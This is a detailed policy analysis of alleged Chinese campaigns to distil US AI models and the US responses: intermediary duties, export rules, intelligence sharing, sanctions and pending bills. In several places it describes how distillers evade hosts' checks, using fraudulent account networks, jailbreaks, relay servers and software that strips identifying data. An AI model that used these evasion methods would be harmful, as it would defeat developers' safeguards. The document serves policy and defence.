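An aggregator such as OpenRouter can add up the requests one customer sends to every company's models, which no single host can do. It has little commercial reason to do this, because it earns more by passing on more requests. OpenRouter has a setting that sends requests only to models whose developers permit distillation, but the customer decides whether to turn it on. CNAS points out that this will not constrain someone determined to ignore the rules.

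Making the setting compulsory would not help much either, because OpenRouter can't tell from a request how the customer will use the answer. Two other duties look more practical for the aggregator: monitoring each customer's combined traffic and attaching a customer code to the requests it forwards. If it gave each host a different code for the same customer, rival developers could not combine their records to build a profile. The aggregator would keep the key and link the codes only when a host reported a suspected campaign.

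Developers can also require an aggregator's customers to have their own accounts with the developer. For a time, OpenRouter offered OpenAI's o3 model only to customers who supplied their own OpenAI key. This let OpenAI apply its usual identity checks while customers still used a single interface. The requirement burdens small software companies, which use aggregators partly to avoid opening an account with every developer.

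These duties would catch a distiller that relies on one aggregator to divide its traffic, but not a distiller that opens several accounts under different names or uses an aggregator outside US jurisdiction. Developers could refuse to supply foreign aggregators that don't pass on customer codes, but those aggregators might buy access through someone else.

Rules for intermediaries cannot reach distillers who run their own routing software, such as the free program LiteLLM, so only the hosts' own checks still apply. Taking down one copy does not help because anyone can install another from the published code. CNAS used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find servers running two Chinese programs popular with transfer stations. A host could treat a connection from such a server as one warning sign among several.

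### Renting chips and buying answers in US law

A distiller may use the cloud twice, first to collect the teacher model's answers and then to train the student model. When collecting answers, the distiller only sends prompts to a model that the host has chosen, but a distiller who rents chips for training brings their own software and can train a model of their choice. US rules have concentrated on chip rental.

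| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Renting chips | Buying answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 order and 2024 proposed rule | Apparently no final rule | Identity checks on foreign customers | Outside the proposal, unless the same account also rents computing |
| Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) | Passed the House, not law | Would give Commerce clear authority | Would reach at least some access, according to CNAS |
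| June 2026 letter to Anthropic | Anthropic restored both models on 1 July | Not affected | Licence for any foreign person's access to two models |
| Commerce's remote-access rule | In force since 19 November 2026 | Licence for large amounts, outside the US only | Covered in some cases, through the chips |

In January 2021 President Trump signed an order requiring the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify their foreign customers, mainly to stop hackers renting American servers under false names. In January 2024 the department proposed a rule under which providers would collect customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and would identify the people who owned or controlled a business customer. The proposal also covered foreign resellers and would require reports when foreigners trained certain large AI models. Those two parts came from a second order, which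 Trump revoked in January 2025. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

The proposal applied to services on which customers can run their own software. An API that only returns a model's answers does not fit that description, so Anthropic and OpenAI could probably have kept selling API access without the new checks. An AWS account gives access to both servers and Bedrock, so a check when the customer opened the account would have covered both.

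The Remote Access Security Act would let the department control remote use of items already under export controls. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it will lapse in January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress enacts it. CNAS expects the Act to cover model APIs, but that depends on what counts as the controlled item. The November rule removed an earlier control on model weights, so the department might have to argue that a customer who sends a prompt is remotely using the chips that process it.

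The letter to Anthropic was more direct, treating API access to a model as an export. The department had taken the opposite view of cloud software in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the letter. If the government's reading stands, the government could require licences for Chinese access to particular models without waiting for Congress, but it would still depend on developers and platforms to identify Chinese customers.

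#### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued the new rule to stop companies getting round chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to BIS's announcement (2026). Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it provides computing above a set threshold to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of 758 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

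The rule requires chip suppliers to obtain evidence of how their data centre customers check their own clients, including for Chinese ownership, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre does not provide this evidence, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. An AI developer could set a similar requirement by contract and withhold its next model from any cloud platform that would not show how it checks customers, though few developers are in a position to try this with Amazon.

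The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, and that it supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS now also says that some past rentals to Chinese companies were already illegal, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

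According to BIS's explanation, as described in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the restriction also applies when a data centre's customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A Singaporean start-up that rented chips in Malaysia and sold a model's answers to a company in Hangzhou might therefore bring the data centre under the restriction.

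Even so, the threshold is high for distillation. If each exchange used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Alibaba's alleged campaign would have averaged about 190,000 to 475,000 tokens a second over three months. If one H100 can produce 1,000 tokens a second while serving many users, 190 to 475 chips would have been enough. That speed is a guess, and at half of it the upper estimate would be 950 chips, above the threshold of 758. But distillers spread their requests over several hosts, so each would have supplied only part of the total.

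The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. It therefore does not apply when a distiller with a working account buys Claude's answers from a server in Virginia.

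## Government intelligence and public warnings

A shell company's registration papers can be genuine without showing who controls it. Anthropic says MiniMax hid behind one, and a cloud platform checking its papers might have found nothing wrong. An intelligence agency can sometimes find the real owner by intercepting messages, following payments through foreign banks or recruiting an employee. In April 2026 the White House promised to tell American AI companies what it knew about distillers, and in September three agencies publicly named six companies.

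### What agencies and companies each know

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications for the US government and also advises on cybersecurity. CNAS wants it to tell developers and cloud platforms who is behind anonymous accounts, which businesses and networks the transfer stations depend on, and how campaigns against different companies are connected. For example, a payment card shared by several accounts may lead Anthropic only to a reseller, but an agency with the reseller's customer records might be able to match the requests to their buyers.

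An intelligence agency would need Anthropic's logs to detect distillation of the company's models. Model hosts hold the prompts, request counts and account histories, and encryption hides the content of traffic between, for example, a relay in Hong Kong and a host in Virginia. Someone who intercepts that traffic can't easily tell whether the customer is distilling a model or translating a contract.

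The agencies' published figures are also much vaguer than the developers'. NSA, CISA and FBI put the total for the six companies they listed at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges. Anthropic's September report counted about 190 million exchanges in five campaigns, nearly all by companies on that list. Using Lambert's figure of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, that would be roughly 2 to 5 trillion tokens from Claude alone.

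Investigators can find some of the missing links without spying. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, a House committee report in April traced transfer stations' relay software to public code repositories, two of which other programmers had copied and modified about 11,000 times. CNAS cites a congressional finding that two large transfer stations send traffic over China Telecom's and China Unicom's networks. Chinese law requires both carriers to cooperate with the security services. The Chinese state could therefore obtain some of this traffic, but that doesn't show it ordered or even noticed the distillation.

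### NSTM-4 and what followed

US officials had accused Chinese companies of distillation before. In January 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he gave no details (Fortune, 2025).

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued the government's first formal finding on 23 April 2026 in a memorandum to the heads of federal departments and agencies, known as NSTM-4. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns through tens of thousands of proxy accounts and using jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. The memorandum named no companies, according to Defense One (2026).

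Kratsios described distilled models more cautiously than some officials did later. He said they could "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, a much weaker claim than saying they match the original. He also warned that distillers could deliberately remove safeguards and the mechanisms that keep a model politically neutral.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) sets out the memorandum's four commitments. The table compares them with the government's public actions since.

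| Commitment in April | Public action since |
|---|---|
| Tell AI companies about campaigns, including the methods and actors | Order for NSA partnerships in June; advisory naming six companies in September |
| Help companies coordinate their defences | Advice to share indicators, but no antitrust guidance on distillation |
| Develop best practices with industry | Recommendations in the September advisory |
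| Explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable | Warnings of sanctions and trade restrictions |

The day after Kratsios issued the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

The June order was part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers military and intelligence uses of AI more broadly. It gave the NSA, the Director of National Intelligence and the secretaries of war and energy 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI, including from "malicious distillation attacks". Under these partnerships, the government may share intelligence, stage mock attacks, help companies vet their staff and carry out joint research. The deadline had passed by the end of October, but the government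 does not appear to have published any account of the results, so it is hard to say what companies have received in private.

In July Kratsios and other officials said Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In the same week CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested the cyber skills of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found them significantly below those of other frontier models. The tests could not show where K3 had acquired its skills.

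### The September advisory

On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published their joint advisory, which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies gave dates for each company and listed American models for most of them. They say, for instance, that StepFun distilled Claude and GPT-5 models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve the coding and agentic skills of its Step 4 model. Anthropic's published accusations do not appear to include StepFun, so the agencies' allegation against it is probably new.

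The U.S. agencies recommended three immediate actions: detect suspicious prompts, accounts and patterns of use; subtly alter the answers sent to suspected distillers; and compare activity across developers, cloud platforms and aggregators. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies did not say who should organise the sharing or what legal protection the participants would need. These questions have held the companies back.

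The agencies used MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, to organise most of the methods they described, and added four that it does not cover. These included central systems that choose between routes by price and availability, and software that automatically strips identifying data from requests. A host would struggle to learn from its own logs how a customer chooses between hosts, so the agencies may have seen some distillers' software or internal documents. They could also have learned this from public code and engineers' writings.

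The agencies took other details from the companies. They repeat Anthropic's account of MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and cite industry reports of proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts. This repetition can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a company ran a campaign, and that investigators are four times as likely to accuse the company if it did than if it did not. One accusation raises the probability to 80%. A second, independent accusation raises it to 94%, but if the second investigator only repeated the first, the probability should stay at 80%.

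### Checking the lists of models

The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Some of those models came out too late to have been used in that training. Comparing release dates shows which versions of DeepSeek's models each American model could have helped to train.

| American models on the list | Release | First DeepSeek model that could plausibly have used them |
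|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | Original V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324 (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | R1-0528 (May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 | May and July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.1 at the earliest; more plausibly V3.2-Exp (September 2025) |
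| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not match the name of any OpenAI product. The agencies may mean GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

The agencies most likely used "R1" and "V3" for whole families of models. In that case the list is possible, but DeepSeek must have kept collecting data until at least the end of September 2025, well after the end date the agencies gave. The agencies also say MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025, three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro. They may have meant M2.1, which followed in December.

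The dates also weaken the agencies' argument that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out distilled data. That figure was for the original V3, and at least eight of the 12 listed models came too late to influence it. DeepSeek also stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

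Buying the data would not have added much either. At the $5 per million tokens assumed earlier, 10 billion tokens would cost $50,000, less than 1% of $5.6 million. Producing equally good data without an American model might have cost far more, and the agencies may have had this in mind. But SecureWorld notes that they offered no cost accounting of their own.

Moonshot's list names the same Google model twice, as "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana". It also includes GPT-3, although OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024 and the agencies date the campaign from "mid-2025". Someone may have copied these names from software settings or usage records. If so, the names might only show which models Moonshot's staff could select, which is weaker evidence than a record of the answers used in training. Chinese developers also use American models for ordinary work. The agencies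 say MiniMax, for example, used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and analyse its own software.

The list also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence lets anyone use, modify and sell the model and does not forbid training on its outputs. Moonshot could have downloaded the model and run it on a single graphics card without a false account or a transfer station. Moonshot might have broken a host's terms by using the model through someone else's service, but it had little reason to do that. Without further facts, GPT-oss-20b does not belong on a list of models that Moonshot maliciously distilled.

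These mistakes don't clear any of the companies. Anthropic's accounts of DeepSeek and Moonshot contain dates, volumes and methods that do not depend on the advisory. But a model's appearance on the agencies' lists does not prove that it helped to train a particular Chinese model.

### How central, and who knew

The agencies infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development. The scale shows that the companies valued the data, but not how much the data improved their models. Joe Khawam, who wrote the Just Security article and supports sanctions, acknowledged in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular company, and the advisory did not show this either.

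The agencies also say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". US intelligence analytic standards define "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80%. If the three agencies used the word that way, they saw a 20 to 45% chance that the government did not know. SecureWorld notes that they presented this as an inference and gave no direct evidence of state control. The House committee report in April had gone further, calling the broader pattern of conduct "strategically directed".

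Saying that Chinese officials were aware of the later campaigns adds little. By the end of April 2026, Anthropic had published its first accusations and the State Department had reportedly written to Beijing, so officials must have known of the allegations. It would be more revealing to know whether officials knew of DeepSeek's work in 2024, or did anything to stop the campaigns after Washington complained.

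### The replies

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment for *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). DeepSeek had addressed part of the charge a year earlier, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. Its researchers told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though its base model had probably absorbed AI-generated text from the web. The agencies' list offers little to refute this denial, but the denial applies only to the original R1, not to DeepSeek's later models.

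The Chinese government responded on the companies' behalf. Its Commerce Ministry accused Washington of turning an ordinary commercial practice into a political weapon and using security agencies to serve private commercial interests, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, but also offered talks between the two governments. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "self-reliance", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

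The ministry also alleged a double standard, pointing out that American developers openly distil Chinese models. The comparison fails for campaigns that relied on fake accounts, because an American company that downloads an open-weight Chinese model has permission to use it. It holds for GPT-oss-20b, because the agencies criticised Moonshot for doing with that model what Nvidia openly does with Chinese models.

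The complaint about commercial interests is harder to dismiss. President Biden's 2022 order on electronic surveillance barred the collection of foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, but allowed their collection to protect national security. The NSA could tell Anthropic which accounts belonged to Moonshot without breaking that rule. Passing on Moonshot's training methods as well would give Anthropic a competitor's secrets.

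### Three channels

The NSA already shares intelligence with companies through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works mainly with defence contractors and keeps most of what it shares unclassified. CNAS considers this a good model because few AI companies have the cleared staff or secure rooms that classified material requires. The NSA set up its AI Security Center within the Collaboration Center in 2023, and NSPM-11 makes the AI Security Center responsible for the NSA's part in the new partnerships. It is the most suitable of the three channels for telling a developer who is behind a set of accounts.

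CAISI is the government's main contact with AI developers on testing and best practices. CNAS wants it to write guidance for smaller developers, such as World Labs and the drug-design company Chai Discovery, which may be targets for distillers but can't afford a large security team. The guidance could cover customer checks, usage limits and ways to spot unusual traffic. It would have to leave out the most effective detection methods, because distillers would read it too.

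The third channel may not exist yet. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, and CNAS was still describing it as a proposal in June 2026. Under the plan, it would circulate warnings about AI security among operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals. These operators need to know about attacks on the AI systems they use, but they hold few records that would reveal a distiller, so a general centre would be a poor substitute for direct exchanges between model hosts.

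H.R. 8283 would add a confidential channel for developers to report campaigns to the government. It would also require the government to determine within 180 days who had carried out extraction attacks and who had supplied the fraudulent accounts, publish a list of the attackers, and update its assessment every year for three years. Khawam argues that regular reports would give Congress and the public a record to examine. They would also give the government a routine opportunity to correct its mistakes.

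### Secrecy and clearances

Public warnings have to omit much of the information that would help defenders most. The three agencies marked their advisory TLP:CLEAR, which allows anyone to share it, so they had to assume that DeepSeek's engineers would read it. They mainly described behaviour, such as round-the-clock use. In 2013, by contrast, the security firm Mandiant released a report on a Chinese military hacking unit with more than 3,000 technical indicators that other organisations could search for on their own networks. Transfer stations change addresses so quickly that a public list would soon be out of date, but companies could use a private feed.

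Even private warnings can expose a source. Suppose an informant at a distiller gives the NSA a list of 400 accounts that the distiller uses. If OpenAI closes exactly those accounts the next morning, the distiller will start looking for the informant. The NSA might hold the list back for weeks, or ask OpenAI to find its own evidence against each account before closing it, but the distiller would go on collecting answers in the meantime.

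CNAS suggests that the government sponsor security clearances for a few investigators at each large developer and cloud platform. A cleared investigator could judge how reliable a tip was, which is not possible with an anonymous list of accounts. But the investigator could not explain the tip to uncleared colleagues or put secret information in a detection rule that hundreds of engineers can read. The US government normally gives clearances only to citizens, which would exclude many foreign staff at AI companies. Clearances would therefore help most in identifying who was responsible in a few important cases, and would do little for everyday blocking.

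### Companies as arms of the state

The partnerships in NSPM-11 are open to "willing" companies, but a company that sells to the government may not feel free to refuse. It also directs agencies to end national security contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with temporary exceptions for some purposes, including sharing threat intelligence. In June, a government order also forced Anthropic to disable two of its models. Developers under this pressure might give the government more information about their customers than the law requires.

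US law makes it easier for the government to give information to companies than to get it from them. Under the Stored Communications Act, a developer may give customer records to a rival, but needs legal process or a specific exception to give them to a government agency. The Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable government searches, can also apply to a private organisation that searches on the government's behalf.

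In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter matched an email attachment to the hash of a known child-abuse image. AOL forwarded the email to a non-profit clearing house, where an analyst opened it. A federal appeals court held that the clearing house was a government entity or agent and that opening the email was a search. If Congress gave an AI-ISAC legal duties like the clearing house's, a customer could argue that the AI-ISAC's staff were also conducting a government search when they read prompts that a developer had forwarded. The Fourth Amendment generally does not protect foreigners abroad, but distillers also use accounts stolen from Americans, whose own prompts may be in the same logs.

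CNAS says any intelligence programme should operate under existing oversight to keep intelligence and commercial activity separate, but does not specify the rules. Under one workable rule, the NSA would send account identifiers with a confidence rating to a developer, which would search its own logs, decide what to do, and report back only how many of the accounts it had confirmed. Agencies would still need legal process to obtain prompts. They would learn less about each campaign, but customers in Europe and elsewhere would have less reason to suspect that anything they type into Claude or ChatGPT may end up at the NSA.

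## Sanctions, export controls and diplomacy

If the NSA tells Anthropic that a group of accounts belongs to Moonshot, Anthropic can close them, but Moonshot loses only a few days and the price of new accounts. In Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), Joe Khawam argues that such defences cannot change a distiller's incentives, because it can expect to gain a lot and lose almost nothing. A government can impose heavier penalties by withholding chips, freezing assets or prosecuting people. By early December 2026, the US government did not appear to have done any of this in response to distillation.

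| Tool | Legal trigger | Who must obey | What it stops | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that a company threatens US security or foreign policy | Anyone supplying items under US export controls | Unlicensed supplies of chips, software and technology | May not cover a model's answers |
| Services ban | President declares an emergency over a foreign threat | US companies and anyone in the United States | The services named in the order | Foreign hosts, and customers using false names |
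| Blocking sanctions | The same declaration, plus a finding that the target fits the order | The same people, and in practice many foreign banks | Almost all dealings with the target | Harm to uninvolved customers and investors |
| Criminal charges | Evidence of a crime such as wire fraud | The defendants | Their travel, and their work if police arrest them | China does not extradite to the United States |
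| Civil suit | A private legal claim, such as unauthorised access | The defendants, and US companies that a court orders to help | An intermediary's websites and servers | Operators can start again elsewhere |
| Diplomatic request | None | Nobody | Whatever the other government agrees to stop | Refusal or delay |

### The Entity List

A supplier needs a licence from BIS to send controlled items to a company on the Entity List, and BIS often starts from a presumption of refusal. A committee of government departments can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Khawam thinks the published accounts of the distillation campaigns already meet the low standard of evidence for listing.

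However, listing a distiller may not stop it from getting answers. The list covers goods, software and technology, and CNAS notes that BIS has not treated cloud computing or API answers as controlled items. When a listed company sends Claude a question, Anthropic keeps the model and the chips and returns only text. CNAS therefore expects listing to damage a company's reputation and require hosts to screen for it, but not necessarily to bar hosts from answering its requests.

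In a later letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department treated API access to two models as an export. If it applied that view to every model, a listed company would need a licence to use any of them, but the department does not appear to have done so.

BIS had already added two of the accused companies to the Entity List, SenseTime in 2019 and Zhipu in January 2025, both for reasons other than distillation. Anthropic alleges that both still obtained Claude's answers later. A clearer legal ban would have duplicated Anthropic's rule against use by Chinese-controlled companies, which Zhipu was allegedly evading with false accounts.

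Listing would hurt a developer mainly by cutting off its supply of chips. In January 2026 the US government began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese buyers case by case, and a listed company could no longer buy them this way. But Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The threat of listing weakens as the United States withholds more chips from all Chinese companies, because a distiller then has less to lose.

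Companies can also get round a listing. Khawam cites research by Kharon, a risk-intelligence firm, showing that listed Chinese technology companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. In 2025 BIS wrote a rule to cover subsidiaries at least half-owned by listed companies, but in November of that year it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

The truce also seems to have protected DeepSeek. The committee approved DeepSeek for listing in 2025, but the department never published the decision, according to The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China’s DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026). More than 100 other companies were in the same position. By June 2026 the department had added nobody to the list for eight months, the longest gap in over a decade, because officials wanted to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. The committee approved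 DeepSeek before Anthropic's first disclosure, so it probably relied on other allegations, such as support for China's military. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that the government had still listed no company over distillation by mid-October.

### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President forbid transactions with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. It can cover services, so it could be used to restrict those that the Entity List does not reach. In 2024, the Treasury used it to ban American companies from supplying certain cloud-based business and design software to anyone in Russia.

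CNAS wants an order under IEEPA that would bar American companies from answering a named distiller's requests or renting it computing power. It first says this would overcome the Entity List's limits, but later says that without the Remote Access Security Act the order could not fully stop American hosts from answering those requests. The first claim is more convincing, because IEEPA already reaches American hosts. The Act might add control over foreign hosts that use American chips.

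The Treasury can fine a company for serving a sanctioned customer even if the company did not know who the customer was, though it is more lenient towards companies with good checks. Sanctioning distillers would therefore give a cloud platform a reason to look for them, even if it loses little from distillation itself. The platform in the earlier weakest-link game needed a penalty of this kind.

The President may not use IEEPA to restrict trade in "information or informational materials", and in 2020 two federal courts relied partly on this exemption to block restrictions on the video app TikTok. The Treasury has long held that the exemption covers only material that already exists when the deal is made. On that reading, the government could forbid Anthropic to write new answers for DeepSeek, but might not be able to forbid the sale of old transcripts.

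The President could use two existing powers without declaring a new emergency. An executive order on cyberattacks already allows blocking sanctions on people who use computers to misappropriate economic resources for commercial advantage. Khawam thinks the order might cover distillation, but it offers no penalty milder than a full block. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 allows sanctions for significant theft of trade secrets. Wildeford and Bearman favour the Act in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* because it also covers people who give a thief significant support, which could include transfer stations. The government first used it in February 2026, against a Russian network that traded in stolen American hacking tools. Unlike those tools, a model's answers may not count as trade secrets.

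### Two plans for escalation

CNAS and Khawam both propose starting with limited measures and adding heavier ones if distillation continues. CNAS says its plan parallels one that Khawam developed with Tim Schnabel, a colleague at the Law Reform Institute, so the two should not count as independent endorsements.

| Stage | CNAS | Khawam |
|---|---|---|
| First | Entity List for foreign aggregators and transfer stations involved in campaigns | Entity List for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax |
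| Next | Blocking sanctions on intermediaries; ban on answering Chinese developers' requests or renting them computing | Blocking sanctions on intermediaries and on individual executives, researchers and engineers; ban on renting the developers computing for training; limits on US investment |
| If distillation continues | Blocking sanctions on the developers | Blocking sanctions on the developers, with the threat of sanctions on foreign cloud companies that serve them |

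CNAS and Khawam would both block intermediaries' assets before those of the developers. CNAS would also begin the Entity listings with intermediaries. This carries less risk of trouble with Beijing, but intermediaries can reopen under new names, and the government would have to keep finding them. To make reopening harder, CNAS wants hosts to look closely at any new intermediary that shares servers, staff or payment channels with a listed one. Khawam's sequence for the listings has the advantage that DeepSeek could not change its name so easily.

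Khawam's services ban has a more serious gap. As described, it covers computing power for training but not a model's answers, so American hosts could lawfully keep supplying answers to a distiller until the final stage. CNAS's proposal would ban supplying either from the second stage.

Only Khawam would sanction individuals. Anthropic says it traced some requests to particular DeepSeek researchers. An engineer who hopes to travel, study or work abroad might refuse to take part in a campaign if it could lead to personal sanctions, although a junior employee may have little choice. The limits on investment would hurt MiniMax, which went public in January 2026, more than DeepSeek, which grew out of its founder's hedge fund.

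The plans date from the spring, when the main suspects were three start-ups. Since then Anthropic has attributed the largest campaign against it to Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York and whose customers are spread around the world. A full block on Alibaba would force American investors, merchants and banks to stop dealing with it, so the threat of a block is much less credible against Alibaba than against Moonshot.

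### Prosecutions and Microsoft's lawsuit

In January 2026 Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, became the first person convicted of AI-related economic espionage, Toner told the Senate. But Ding lived in California, within reach of US prosecutors, and took confidential files. The government does not appear to have charged anyone over the distillation campaigns.

A company can use the courts against an intermediary, as Microsoft did in December 2024. In a federal court in Virginia, it sued ten unidentified people who had used stolen Azure keys to sell access to OpenAI's image generator. Customers used the generator to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the service. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft reported that members of the group then began guessing at one another's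 identities and that some wrote to its lawyers to blame others. About two months after filing, Microsoft named four defendants. It also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

Anthropic could follow the same steps against a transfer station by suing its unnamed operators, asking the court to seize its American-registered web addresses, and demanding records from the American companies it relied on. The group Microsoft called Storm-2139, for example, passed its traffic through Cloudflare, an American network company. A station's customer records could be more useful than its website because they might show which developer bought the access.

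The precedent is weaker against a station that pays for its own accounts. Microsoft could show that its customers' keys had been stolen, whereas Anthropic might have to rely on the use of false names and breaches of its terms. A station can also move to addresses and servers that American courts can't reach. Wildeford and Bearman still recommend such suits because the proxy business depends on low legal risk.

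### Host governments and allies

CNAS wants the State Department to send a démarche, a formal diplomatic request, to the governments of places where transfer stations and aggregators operate. The department would ask them to enforce their own laws and would offer technical help. American prosecutors would separately ask for evidence about particular operators, and the Treasury would warn banks about the trade. The warning would have limited effect on sales to Chinese customers, who can pay in yuan through a Chinese marketplace, so an American bank might see only the station's payments to the developer.

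CNAS found relay servers concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore, where the prospects for legal cooperation differ. Hong Kong suspended its legal assistance agreement with the United States in 2020 on Beijing's instructions, so a request there is unlikely to achieve much. Singapore is more promising. It does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but in February 2025 it charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would receive computer servers. A transfer station that lies to Anthropic about its customers might commit a similar offence under Singapore law.

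Other allies have done little in public about distillation itself. Despite the State Department's reported warnings in April, no allied government appears to have sanctioned a company over the distillation campaigns. Britain has helped to test the cyber capabilities of Chinese models. Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in 2025, and Italy restricted its app, but both did so to protect the security or privacy of users' data.

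In August 2025, agencies from 12 other countries joined the NSA, CISA and FBI in a warning about Chinese intrusions into telecommunications networks, but only the three American agencies issued the distillation advisory. Allies may doubt the evidence or see distillation as a commercial dispute between American and Chinese companies.

### H.R. 8283 and the BLADE Act

According to its official title, H.R. 8283 is meant to stop foreign adversaries from "extracting key technical features of closed-source, American-owned artificial intelligence models" and thereby threatening national security. The bill's findings list model weights and architectures among the things attackers obtain this way, although distillation provides neither. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to none on 22 April 2026, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

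The bill would also require the government to identify any foreign state agencies that helped the attackers and to draw up a strategy for working with allies. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the cost at $35 million up to 2031, with extra work equivalent to five full-time employees. The office expects the penalties to affect very few additional people and companies.

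On 5 August, US senators from both parties introduced a tougher version, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act. The table compares it with H.R. 8283 as introduced.

| | H.R. 8283 | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Department in charge | State for the first assessment and the public list; Commerce for most other duties | Commerce |
| Entity List | Committee must vote on whether to add attackers and their helpers | Commerce must add them |
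| Blocking sanctions | President may impose them | President must impose them |
| Way out | President can simply decline to act | President can waive either penalty by certifying to Congress that this is in the national interest |

The House bill's deadline for Entity List decisions applies only to companies that the government identifies after its first assessment. DeepSeek and the others would most likely appear in that first assessment, so the House text as introduced would not force a vote on them. The BLADE Act covers companies identified at either stage.

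Both bills' definitions of intermediaries also miss some important ones. A company counts if it is in China, works under a Chinese company's control, or carries out extraction itself. An independent reseller in Singapore that knowingly sold accounts to DeepSeek might therefore not be covered. Microsoft's named defendants were based in four places, and only a location in Hong Kong would automatically meet the definition. Yet a Hong Kong reseller whose only customers were students in Shenzhen would count as a "fraudulent account network provider", even if none of the students trained a model. If the government identified that reseller, the BLADE Act would require the President to block its assets or issue a waiver.

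The same would apply to the honest Paris start-up described earlier, which trains a small model on answers it paid for. The BLADE Act keeps the House bill's broad definition of an attack but removes most of the government's discretion, which makes the definition much more dangerous.

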